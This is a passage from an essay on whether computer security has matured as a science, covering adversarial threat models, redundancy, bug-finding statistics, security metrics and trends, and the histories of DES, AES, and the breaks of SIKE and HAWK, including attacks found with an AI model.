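A flaw that almost never shows up by chance can be easy to trigger on purpose. Suppose a program accepts a 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one of the roughly 18 quintillion possible values. A tester who tries a billion values a second needs about 585 years to get through them all. In ordinary use, with a thousand random inputs a second, the bad value would come up about once in 585 million years. A structural engineer would be right to ignore a hazard that rare. But if the program contains a line that compares the input with that value, somebody who reads the code can see the number and type it in. The trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics was dangerous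 because the people who planted it knew how to trigger it, even though ordinary users were never going to do so by accident.

Reading the code doesn't always reveal the special number, because a programmer can store only a scrambled version of it, made with a function that nobody knows how to reverse. The reader then knows that a bad input exists but has to search for it as blindly as the tester. So the relevant worst case is the worst that a given attacker can bring about. Fred Schneider's draft textbook chapter (2007) ranks attackers from careless insiders to organised crime and hostile states, which gives designers a starting point for a threat model.

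Prepaid electricity meters are an everyday example. Customers bought a token at a shop and put it in the meter. According to Anderson and Needham, one system protected the amount of money recorded on the token but not the tariff code, which set the price of electricity. Accidental errors in the code might have made electricity more expensive for some customers and cheaper for others, and over many customers they might roughly have cancelled out. But a cheat would set the price to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and the meter would run almost forever.

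### Backups stop multiplying safety

Engineers who fear accidents install spares. Suppose a plant has three pumps and each is out of order on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three are out on the same day once in a billion days:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that the pumps fail independently. If all three are the same model and someone has learned how to stop that model, the second and third add almost no protection.

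*Byzantine fault tolerance* is a form of redundancy in which several computers do the same work and compare results, so that the system gives the right answer even if a minority of them behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Schneider explains why this is not enough by itself against an intelligent adversary. The method assumes that the failure of one copy makes the failure of another no more likely. That is reasonable for hardware faults in separate machines, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, so the attacker can repeat it.

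For secrets, extra copies actually make things worse. If each machine that stores a confidential file has a 1 percent chance of a breach this year, and the breaches are independent, then three machines give

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 percent

as the chance that the file gets out, because the thief needs only one copy.

Satellite television had a similar problem. According to Anderson and Needham, the decoder and smartcard in one system exchanged the same messages at the same time for every viewer. One paying subscriber could post a record of those messages on the internet, and people without a subscription could use it to unscramble a programme they had videotaped. They never had to defeat a card, so the use of thousands of separate cards did not stop them.

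Accidents can also defeat redundancy. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out most of the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they try to prevent it by looking for such causes and separating the spares. When there is an adversary, they have to assume that the adversary is looking for common causes too. Using different designs for the copies helps, but less than it would if the copies failed independently. If three pumps each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion. But a saboteur can disable three different pumps by learning three tricks, which is perhaps three times the work of learning one.

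### Hazards that move

When a pay-TV customer stopped paying, the broadcaster used to send the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the command, a trick known as the "Kentucky Fried Chip". Later, somebody obtained a secret key, possibly by probing the circuits of a single card, and people used it to revive other disabled cards. Anderson and Needham put the industry's losses from pay-TV attacks at hundreds of millions of pounds.

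The piracy rate in any one year of this period would have been little help in predicting the next year's. Wind, by contrast, doesn't start to blow from the north because an engineer has strengthened a bridge against wind from the west. The engineer can also use a century of weather records, because that weather didn't depend on what anyone was building.

An intelligent adversary can change the amount of hazard as well as its direction. Schneider observes that growing dependence on computers makes them more attractive to attack, and that nothing similar drives earthquakes, thunderstorms or the stray particles that upset computer chips. A payment system attracts more thieves when more money passes through it, so its owner's losses may rise even after its defences improve.

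Some security knowledge does not go stale. The advice that Anderson and Needham drew from broken protocols, to state names, times and purposes explicitly in each message, is as good now as it was in 1995. Including Bob's name in the second message still stops Lowe's attack, and no intruder can adapt to make that attack work again. But an intruder can attack another part of the system instead, so this knowledge does not necessarily reduce the total number of break-ins.

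A hazard can respond to a defence without being intelligent. When doctors treat an infection with an antibiotic, the drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and any resistant ones survive and multiply. After enough rounds of treatment, the drug stops working. The bacteria planned nothing, but the hazard still responded to the defence, so it counts as an adversary in the sense that includes processes as well as agents. Goodhart's law is similar, in that people can optimise a measure until it stops tracking what it stood for without meaning any harm.

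Bacteria lack much of what makes Charlie dangerous. They mutate at random, and selection keeps the mutations that help. They can't read a description of the drug and go straight to its weak point, so redundancy works rather well against them. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A, and one in 100 million resists drug B by a different mechanism. If a patient takes both drugs from the start, only about one bacterium in 10 quadrillion resists both, and most infections contain far fewer bacteria than that. This is roughly why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. The protection weakens if the patient takes the drugs one after another, because the bacteria can then evolve resistance to each drug separately.

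The effects of an adversary come in degrees. Blind selection is enough to make a hazard adapt. Finding one input among 2⁶⁴, or the one weakness that all the spares share, usually takes an understanding of the design or a search guided by clues along the way.

### One flaw is enough, unless the defender can find nearly all of them

A defender has to close every way into a system, because an intruder needs only one. The numerical version of this common argument goes back to Ross Anderson's 2001 work on the economics of security, and made-up round figures are enough to show when it holds.

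Suppose that someone searching a program would take M hours on average to find one particular bug, and that each hour of searching is as likely to find it as any other. The chance of missing it in one hour is then about 1 − 1/M, and the chance of missing it for T hours is that number multiplied by itself T times, which is close to e^(−T/M). So the chance of finding it within T hours is

P = 1 − e^(−T/M)

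Let the program have a million exploitable bugs, each with an M of a billion hours. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours has only one chance in a million of finding any particular bug. But there are a million of them, so the attacker expects to find one, and has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. The defender spends 10 million hours, which is 5,000 people working for a year, and finds nearly 10,000 bugs. The chance that the attacker's bug was among them is

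1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1 percent

The defender has worked 10,000 times as hard and has barely inconvenienced the attacker.

The result depends heavily on T being small compared with M. The table shows what happens when the defender has more time, with the same million bugs and the same attacker.

| Defender's hours | Chance of having found a given bug | Bugs left | Bugs the attacker expects to find in 1,000 hours |
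|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 990,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 368,000 | 0.37 |
| 3 billion | 95% | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| 5 billion | 99.3% | 6,700 | 0.007 |

Once the defender has searched for several times as long as M, the attacker usually fails. In this example, that search would require more than two million people working for a year, which no company can afford, though hours of machine search also count towards T.

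The defender does much better if the program has fewer bugs. Suppose it has only 100, and each takes 100,000 hours to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours still expects to find one, so the two programs look equally bad at the start. But the defender's 10 million hours are now 100 times the average needed to find each bug, and the chance that even one survives is practically zero. The owner therefore can't tell from an early run of discoveries whether the supply of bugs is nearly endless or almost finished. To find out, the owner has to keep finding and fixing bugs and see whether new ones become harder to find.

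The formula also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, but bugs in real programs vary. If one program contained both sets of bugs, an attacker would expect to find about two in 1,000 hours, one from each set. A defender who had already spent 10 million hours would have removed all the easy bugs and 1 percent of the hard ones, so the attacker would expect to find only about one. This variation helps the defender, because the bugs that attackers are most likely to find are also the ones that the defender is most likely to have fixed.

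The calculation also depends on the assumptions that both sides search with equal skill, that owners install every patch immediately, and that no patch or new feature introduces bugs. A defender who can read the source code may search faster than an outsider. But a program that adds features every month may gain bugs as quickly as the defender removes them, in which case T never catches up with M.

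The last assumption is that one bug gets the attacker everything. Schneider objects to the idea that a system is secure only when it has no vulnerabilities. Some vulnerabilities have no working exploit, others are too hard for the attackers the system faces to exploit, and the designer can often limit the damage from the rest. Schneider adds that it is risky to ignore a vulnerability just because nobody can exploit it today.

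Limiting damage can be worth a lot. Suppose an intruder has to break through two separate layers, each with a million bugs of the kind above, and divides 1,000 hours equally between them. The intruder has a 39 percent chance of getting through each layer and about a 15 percent chance of getting through both, compared with 63 percent if there were only one layer. With 2,000 hours, the chance of getting through both rises to 40 percent. The second layer roughly amounts to making attackers work longer, which may be enough if the target is worth little to them.

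### Can anyone show that a system is secure?

A bridge that has stood for fifty years has passed a kind of test. A computer that has gone fifty years without a known break-in may be secure, but it may also be that nobody tried to break in, or that somebody did and the owner never noticed. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has argued on these grounds that no observation can show a system to be secure, though a single break-in can show that it isn't.

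Precautions are much easier to add to a list of security advice than to remove from it. Suppose an expert says that a network can't be secure without a certain precaution. To refute this, someone would have to produce a secure network that lacks the precaution, and nobody can show that a network is secure. If a network without the precaution has had no trouble, the expert can say it was lucky.

Herley and van Oorschot connect problems of this kind to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must run some risk of being proved wrong. Popper complained of theories that their followers could fit to any observation. The British banks' position on phantom withdrawals had this flaw, since no complaint could count against it.

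Herley and van Oorschot argue that a mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty, because it establishes only what follows from its assumptions, and only observation can show whether those assumptions fit the world. Physicists, for example, often assume that there is no air when they calculate how things fall. That assumption works well for a brick and badly for a feather, and mathematics alone cannot show which kind of object is falling.

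An adversary makes this gap between model and world much more serious because an adversary looks for the errors. If a bridge engineer's model is slightly wrong, the wind exposes the error only by chance. Schneider counts any means of violating an assumption that a system relies on as an attack, so an intruder can use the assumptions of a proof as a list of places to try. For example, the logic of 1989 assumed that participants were trustworthy, and Lowe's attack violated that assumption by using an untrustworthy one.

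The US Defense Department worried about this enough to ask JASON, a group of scientists who advise it, whether security could become a science. In the question, which *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) reprints, the department complained that its methods "have become an arms race with our adversaries" and that it often couldn't tell whether a change had made a network more or less secure. JASON answered that, unlike physics, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity has no intrinsic laws of nature.

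Spring and colleagues think this is the wrong test. They point out that philosophers of science have largely moved on from the idea that science consists of universal laws that a single observation can overturn. Since Thomas Kuhn's work in 1962, many have held that scientists reason with worked examples and models, and more recent philosophers stress explanations of how a mechanism produces its effects. Whether biology has laws is in dispute. Popper's rule also doesn't help working researchers design reliable observations, which is what they most need help with.

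They take five common complaints about their field and answer each:

- *Experiments are too risky or unethical.* Researchers can make structured observations of what happens anyway, as astronomers do.
- *Nobody can reproduce a result.* Exact repetition is only one way to check a finding. Researchers can also vary the conditions or look for separate evidence that points the same way.
- *Security has no laws of nature.* An account of how an attack works can make it intelligible without a law.
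- *Specialists don't share a common language.* They can translate between specialities, as other scientists do.
- *It is only engineering.* The field needs both engineering and science.

On this view, security is already a science, and the useful question is why its results are so unsatisfactory. A post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, draws a distinction that partly eases the dispute. A science *of* security would be a discipline in its own right, centered on incidents and the response to them. Science *for* security means borrowing from mathematics, economics or psychology to make better decisions, which plainly happens already.

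Spring and colleagues are right that Popper's test would exclude civil engineering as well, since nobody can show by observation that a bridge will survive every future storm. But the two fields still differ. Fifty years of wind records help an engineer predict the next year's wind, because the wind doesn't react to the bridge. The number of break-ins depends on how hard attackers tried as well as on how strong the system was, and counts of break-ins are unreliable. Schneider noted in 2007 that no authoritative figures on successful attacks existed, since some victims hide them and others gain by exaggerating.

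Researchers can make a security claim testable by specifying the attacker's skill, access and time. "This system is secure" is hard to disprove, but the owner can test the claim that "five skilled people with the source code and 1,000 hours can't read another user's files" by hiring five such people. If they succeed, the claim is false. If they fail, the claim gains some support, though less than a load test gives a claim about a beam's strength, because a sixth person may know a trick that the five didn't.

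## Has computer security improved since the 1970s?

Attack tests of this kind are nearly as old as the field, and Anderson noted in 1972 that no known tiger team had failed. Schell's *Computer Security* (1979) describes the tests he took part in. In each one, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. In one test, the team requested the password file by name from an IBM computer that held sensitive information about the choice of Air Force suppliers. The computer printed every user's password and kept no record of the request.

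Requiring security by contract and fixing reported flaws didn't help much. The contract for one command system required it to be secure, but the team judged the system beyond repair. Honeywell corrected every flaw the team had reported in Multics, but the team then broke into the corrected version through a flaw the corrections had introduced. The Defense Intelligence Agency let teams from the intelligence community attack one of its systems from July 1971 to August 1972. An account quoted on Multicians, a website about the history of Multics, calls the result a disaster for the agency.

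Computers are more secure than they were in the 1970s. A modern phone, for example, won't reveal its owner's passwords to a stranger. But attackers have improved too, and they have far more to steal.

### The Grand Challenges of 2003

In November 2003 about fifty specialists met in Virginia to set long-term goals for security research. The Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006) records those goals and why the specialists were alarmed. Reported security incidents had risen from 6 in 1988 to more than 143,000 in 2003, and the Slammer worm had infected 90 percent of vulnerable machines in under half an hour.

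The specialists wanted goals that somebody could check later. The table gives their tests of success, the grades from Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?* (2024), and a score for the end of 2025. *Pass or Fail?* drew on feedback from the original participants.

| Challenge | Test of success | Grade in 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End epidemic attacks, such as worms, viruses, spam and floods of junk traffic, by 2014 | No more outbreaks or internet-wide disruptions | B− | Not met. The NotPetya attack spread across the world in 2017, and spam continues |
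| Make important new systems trustworthy, such as electronic voting and medical records | Medical databases survive severe attacks without human help | F | Not met. In 2024 ransomware crippled Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims |
| Measure security risk as well as banks measure financial risk, within ten years | Buyers can predict what security spending will achieve | Incomplete | Not met |
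| Give ordinary users security they understand and privacy they control | Users accept the technology and are in control of it | D | Not met. Phones handle much of their own security, but few users know what their devices share |

Eugene Spafford, who chaired the workshop, was harsher than the graders. In *Happy Anniversary*, a 2013 post on the blog of CERIAS, his research centre at Purdue, he saw no measurable progress on any of the four challenges and thought the field had lost ground on at least two. Many participants agreed when they met again online in 2023, according to *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*, a retrospective by the workshop's chairs.

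The B− for epidemic attacks looks generous, because the specialists had modeled their goal on the eradication of smallpox. Worms that crash thousands of machines for show did become rarer, but criminals turned to *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers whose owners usually notice nothing, and *ransomware*, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The specialists had barely considered ransomware in 2003, and none of them had imagined the cryptocurrency that makes the payments practical. They had also expected a complete solution, with work on all four challenges costing $400 million to $600 million over ten years.

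The challenge of measuring risk matters most for maturity, and the retrospective found little progress on it in twenty years. Some participants blamed the word "risk", which means different things to a shop and to an army. Risk is also hard to calculate because failures in networked systems aren't independent, a problem that the 2006 report had already identified and that also weakens backups. The standard set by financial risk management was perhaps lower than it sounded, since banks' risk models failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis.

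### Why counting flaws misleads

The specialists also hoped to stop the rise in reported vulnerabilities. The number of reports is a poor measure of security, because it depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as on how many exist.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each would take an average of 100,000 hours of searching to find. If researchers search for 1,000 hours in a year, they will find about 10. Now suppose the maker removes half of the flaws, and researchers search for 4,000 hours the next year. They will report about 20 flaws, twice as many as the year before, although the program has half as many.

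Real projects show a similar link between effort and vulnerability counts. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and 21 for Tomcat, a program that runs websites. In both projects, the number of people who contributed security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This doesn't show which caused which, since a run of bad flaws may draw in more people to fix them.

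Vulnerability counts also miss some improvements. A designer may add a defence that makes a whole class of flaws nearly harmless, but each flaw in the class will still count as a vulnerability. Or a system may take on a new security job, such as encrypted remote login, and flaws in code that nobody used to worry about will start to count too.

### Milk or wine?

A better method is to follow one body of code and see whether people find fewer flaws in it over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and patching flaws has barely reduced the number left for attackers.

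In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether software becomes more or less secure with age. They deliberately chose a favourable case, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. If flaws weren't running out there, they presumably weren't running out in less careful projects either.

The researchers collected OpenBSD vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, using the project's own security page and four public databases. They then searched old versions of the source code by hand to find where each flaw first appeared. This let them separate "foundational" flaws, already present in version 2.3 at the start of the study, from flaws introduced in later code.

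Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were foundational. The fifteen versions came out about six months apart. People found 39 of the foundational flaws during the first five versions, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five. Statistical tests supported the decline, but it was slow. The median lifetime of a foundational flaw was at least 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter acknowledge some weaknesses in the study. They had no record of how many people were searching for vulnerabilities or how skilled those people were, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest in old code. They also sometimes had to count several fixes as one flaw, which may make the software look safer than it was. The other 53 vulnerabilities came in with new code, so the system as a whole improved less than its oldest part.

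In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended earlier work to 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became more secure with age, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities as OpenBSD for the same amount of code, and they were easier to exploit.

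So old code does seem to improve if people keep repairing it.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

None of these studies covers the internet as a whole. Jason Healey and Tarang Jain tried to measure security at that scale in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025). Healey is a researcher at Columbia University who has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House, and Jain is his student. They listed what people would expect to see if defenders were gaining, and sorted the list into *threat* (what attackers do and how hard they find it), *vulnerability* (how easy systems are to attack) and *consequence* (the harm that results). They then looked for trends in figures that companies and government agencies already publish.

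| Heading | Indicator and who measured it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time before a victim detects and ejects an intruder (Mandiant) | Over 400 days in 2011, about 12 by 2025 |
| Threat | Time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation (Google) | 63 days in 2018, 5 in 2023 |
| Threat | Zero-days as a share of exploited flaws (Google) | 62% in 2020, 70% in 2023 |
| Vulnerability | Scanned programs with none of ten common kinds of serious flaw (Veracode) | 23% in 2010, 32% in 2020, 52% in 2025 |
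| Vulnerability | Median time to fix a serious flaw (Cobalt) | 112 days in 2017, 37 in 2024 |
| Vulnerability | Share of flaws found in attack tests that are serious (Cobalt) | 20%, falling to 11% |
| Consequence | Incidents that companies report each quarter (Cyentia) | 6.5 times as many as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident (Cyentia) | 15.2 times as high as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Total ransomware payments (Chainalysis) | Down 35% in 2024 |

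Healey and Jain concluded that defenders had improved on threat and vulnerability, but that consequences had not fallen to match. Schneier (2025) welcomed the work in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, saying that he could previously give only a "hand-wavy" guess about who was winning.

Some of the threat indicators could support the opposite conclusion. Healey and Jain treat the fall from 63 days to 5 as good news, because attackers who could once reuse an old flaw for years now have to hurry. But the fall is bad news for a hospital that needs a month to install a patch. The rise in zero-days is just as ambiguous. In *Is Defense Winning?*, an earlier set of slides from the project, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) concede that many of the indicators are ambiguous alone but argue that they are informative in groups. That is reasonable if a group of indicators could also show that defenders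 are losing, but the argument would be more convincing if they had said beforehand what result would count as losing.

Faster detection is better evidence of improvement. Ransomware gangs shorten Mandiant's average detection time by announcing themselves, but the average still fell when Healey and Jain allowed for this. Part of the fall may come from intruders finishing sooner, though. The same slides cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals took an average of 84 minutes in 2022, and 62 minutes in 2023, to move beyond the first machine they entered.

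Veracode's figures cover only programs whose owners pay for scanning, and the list of ten common flaws has changed several times since 2010. Nearly all of the companies in the table also sell security products or services. Healey and Jain admit that "much of this data has issues" but argue that policymakers need to know the direction of a trend more than its exact size, and can trust that direction more when separate sources agree.

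The project's 2026 update, published by Aspen Digital, covers only software security and is again mostly hopeful. But it estimates that the average vulnerability has recently become nearly a third less exploitable, whereas Healey and Jain, using the same scoring system, had put the drop at half. It also reports that the share of programs with known flaws left unfixed for more than a year rose from 42 to 49 percent. Owners are fixing flaws slightly faster but still falling behind, partly because their engineers are busy with new features.

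### What an exploit costs

A market price avoids some of these problems, because it reflects how hard a system is for skilled attackers to break. Brokers buy exploits and sell them, mostly to governments. Healey and colleagues cite one broker, Crowdfense, which in 2019 priced a method of taking over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything at $3 million. By 2024 the price was $5 million. American consumer prices rose by roughly 23 percent over that period, so the real increase was about 36 percent.

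At $200 an hour, $5 million would pay one person for about twelve years of full-time work, whereas Schell's team needed hours or days. The comparison is crude, but it is probably the clearest sign that the best-defended products have become much harder to attack.

The evidence is thin, however. A broker's advertised price is an offer, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone accepted it. Prices also rise when more governments want to spy on phones, even if the phones are no safer. Healey and colleagues propose an index that would track the prices of a basket of similar exploits, like a consumer price index. Even that would be a poor measure of an ordinary company's security, because criminals can often get in with a stolen password.

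### What attacks cost

Estimates of losses are even less reliable. The most quoted series puts the global damage from cybercrime at $3 trillion in 2015, $6 trillion in 2021 and $10.5 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is a forecast from an article published in November 2020, and it matches $6 trillion growing at 15 percent a year for four years. It would equal about 9 percent of world output in 2025, which is hard to believe.

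The FBI's count of complaints from victims has risen sharply, but it includes investment scams and other frauds in which nobody breaks into a computer. Cyentia's figures on companies are more useful. They suggest that a typical firm was 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as in 2008, and that the median loss had grown nearly eightfold as a share of revenue. Some of the rise in incidents must come from better reporting, since many governments now require companies to disclose breaches. But better reporting does not easily explain the whole rise, especially the rise in losses.

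The averages also hide a difference by company size. Since 2008, the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. This difference may explain why software can improve while losses grow, since Veracode and Cobalt measure organisations that pay for testing, and many of the victims are probably organisations that don't. Healey and Jain add that pressure from defenders may leave "fewer but fiercer predators" by driving out the weaker criminal groups.

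### Does it matter if computers stay insecure?

In *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argued that society had done remarkably well despite moving much of its business onto insecure computers. Experts had predicted a digital catastrophe for decades, and none had happened. Odlyzko thought people cope by adapting, however untidily, methods that already worked in the physical world, and he expected this to remain good enough. For example, a bank whose computers can be broken into can still watch for odd payments and reverse them.

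Some of the evidence supports him. Insurance payouts for catastrophic cyber incidents have fallen, and the American banks that Ross Anderson studied tolerated a little fraud without much trouble.

One answer is Herley's point that a lack of known break-ins doesn't show that a system is secure. Schell illustrated this in 1979 with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The Germans saw no proof that anyone had broken it and trusted it until the end of the war, while the British read their messages. Espionage doesn't show up in economic growth, and a hostile state that could shut down a power grid may have had no reason to do so yet.

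Coping also depends on being able to undo the damage. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can make a stolen medical file secret again. Healey and Jain found no solid count of deaths from cyberattacks, so the record leaves out the worst kind of harm. Attacks also increasingly stop physical work. No national government or American state declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015, but several have since, most of them in 2021, when ransomware shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. In September 2025 an attack halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks.

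Odlyzko's argument holds up well for ordinary theft and fraud. It is much weaker as a forecast of rare disasters, because a few decades without one are weak evidence about what a capable attacker could do in a war.

### Marks on the four tests

Computer security still cannot reliably predict losses. Insurers estimate them to set premiums, but they rely on past claims, which can become a poor guide when attackers change their methods.

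The evidence that codes of practice work is encouraging but not conclusive. Risk has fallen at large companies, as we would expect if money and discipline protect companies. But large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, so we can't tell from the figures whether following a code reduced the risk.

It is unclear whether security failures now cause more or less harm for a given amount of computer use. Harm per company has risen. But fewer than one person in ten was online in 2003, compared with nearly seven in ten two decades later, and each user now does far more online. Harm per payment or per hour online may well have fallen, but there is no reliable data over time to check this.

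Computer security does best at retaining knowledge. Flaws that OpenBSD's developers repaired in 1999 mostly stayed repaired, so the old code became safer. Programmers have been slower to apply such lessons to new code. Shi and colleagues found that the developers of OpenBSD and Firefox tended to make the same kinds of mistake, especially in managing memory, where Multics already had good defences in the 1970s.

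## Which parts of computer security did mature, and why those?

A few parts of computer security do far better on the four tests than the field as a whole. The cipher that protects most of the world's bank payments has withstood 25 years of attacks. One of the most common kinds of software flaw is disappearing from Android phones, and researchers have proved that a small operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. All of these face intelligent adversaries, so adversaries alone can't explain why the rest of the field has done badly.

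### A cipher with a short key

*Symmetric encryption* uses the same secret key to lock and unlock a message. The US government published its first open standard for it, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM had designed the cipher with advice from the National Security Agency. Its key was 56 bits long, which the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman immediately criticized as too short. They estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

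Trying every key, or *brute force*, works against any cipher of this kind if the attacker has enough time. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. The table shows how long it would take to try every key of a given length at that speed.

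| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 57 bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 19 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 quintillion years |

Key length is therefore a safety margin, like the safety factors in a building code, but it is much easier to increase. Doubling the load a steel cable can hold takes about twice as much steel, whereas doubling the time needed to break a cipher takes one more bit of key.

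Designers can estimate how quickly growing computing power will use up the margin. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a report for the American standards agency NIST, applied the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months. Each doubling removes one bit of the margin. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a DES key, so by that rule it would become as weak as DES was in 1998 108 years later, in about 2106. Mouha thought it prudent to plan for computing power to keep growing, even though chips can't shrink forever.

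The design of DES held up well. Mitsuru Matsui found a shortcut in 1993, but it needed about 2⁴³ known messages encrypted with the same key, and few eavesdroppers ever get that many. DES was eventually broken because its key was too short, as its critics had predicted 21 years earlier.

### Twenty-five years of attacks on AES

NIST started looking for a replacement in 1997, the year before someone built the machine. In an open competition, cryptographers from several countries submitted 15 ciphers and then spent two years attacking one another's. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won and became NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). Nearly every web browser, bank card and phone now uses it.

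AES arranges 16 bytes of a message in a four-by-four grid. In a typical round, it replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways, mixes the bytes in each column, and combines the grid with material from the key. After two rounds, a change to one byte of the message has spread to all sixteen. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Moving from the shortest key to the longest requires 40 percent more rounds and gives an attacker 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to search.

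The designers had a good argument that the best-known attacks of the day would fail. In *differential cryptanalysis*, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and watches for a pattern in how the difference spreads. Any such pattern across four rounds of AES has to survive at least 25 table lookups that change it unpredictably, with at best a 1 in 64 chance at each:

(1/64)²⁵ = 1/2¹⁵⁰

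Only 2¹²⁸ different 16-byte messages exist, so the attacker runs out of messages long before the pattern is likely to appear. This argument covers one family of attacks, and nobody has proved that AES resists every attack. People trust AES mostly because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it.

People who try to break a cipher usually attack a version with fewer rounds and see how far they get. When NIST chose Rijndael in 2000, the best attack on the 128-bit version reached 7 of the 10 rounds and needed almost every possible message. Mouha found in 2021 that the best comparable attack still reached 7. Few other predictions in computer security have held up as well as cryptographers' original estimate of the cipher's security margin, which two decades of public attacks barely changed.

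One kind of attack does reach all ten rounds. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, tested keys in groups and reused the parts of the calculation that similar keys share. This reduced the work from 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹²⁶ encryptions. They put the attack at 3 to 5 times faster than brute force and said it posed no practical threat. The 120 quintillion years in the table above would become about 32 quintillion. On Mouha's rule, the attack shortens the defender's 108 years by roughly three.

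The latest challenge came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on seven-round AES that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found almost by itself. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still covered only seven rounds and required the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called it a small increment. He added that nobody can run an attack of that size, so the speedup is only theoretical.

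### SIKE, and why public-key encryption breaks more often

Green was much more impressed by what the same model did to a public-key scheme. Designers of symmetric ciphers can make them as messy as they like, and the mess is hard to untangle. Public-key encryption has to be easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse, except for the person with the secret key. That requires a neat mathematical structure. People have found only a handful that work, and attackers can search them for patterns the designers missed.

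Cryptographers need new structures partly because a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most of the internet relies on. NIST has been collecting *post-quantum* replacements since 2016. One candidate, SIKE, was based on a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In this method, Alice and Bob each take a secret route from one mathematical curve to another and publish where they end up. An eavesdropper sees the start and the end, but finding the route between them seemed to take an impossible amount of work.

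But to arrive at a shared secret, Alice and Bob also had to publish where their routes carried certain points. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed that an attacker can use this extra information to recover a secret route. The attack relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, before anyone had proposed SIDH.

NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its process on 5 July 2022, and the attack appeared on 30 July. According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the published program broke the smallest proposed version in less than an hour on a single processor core and the largest in about 20 hours. It also solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for the smallest version to ten minutes.

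A longer key would not have protected SIKE from this attack, because a safety margin only protects against attacks that resemble the ones its designers knew about. Each extra bit doubles the work of a brute-force search, but the work this attack requires grows so slowly with key size that no usable size is safe.

HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, fared better in one way, because the work needed to break it still grows exponentially with key size. NIST's reviewers had kept it through two rounds over two years. Mythos Preview then used about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a symmetry in its structure that reduced the work of breaking a small version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would repair HAWK but make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as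 AI Fuels Security Debate* reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

Green found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools were well known, and the model applied them more thoroughly than people had. Years of review are therefore a poor measure of how much testing a scheme has had. SIKE's underlying method was eleven years old when it was broken, but few people understood both the cryptography and the relevant theorem.

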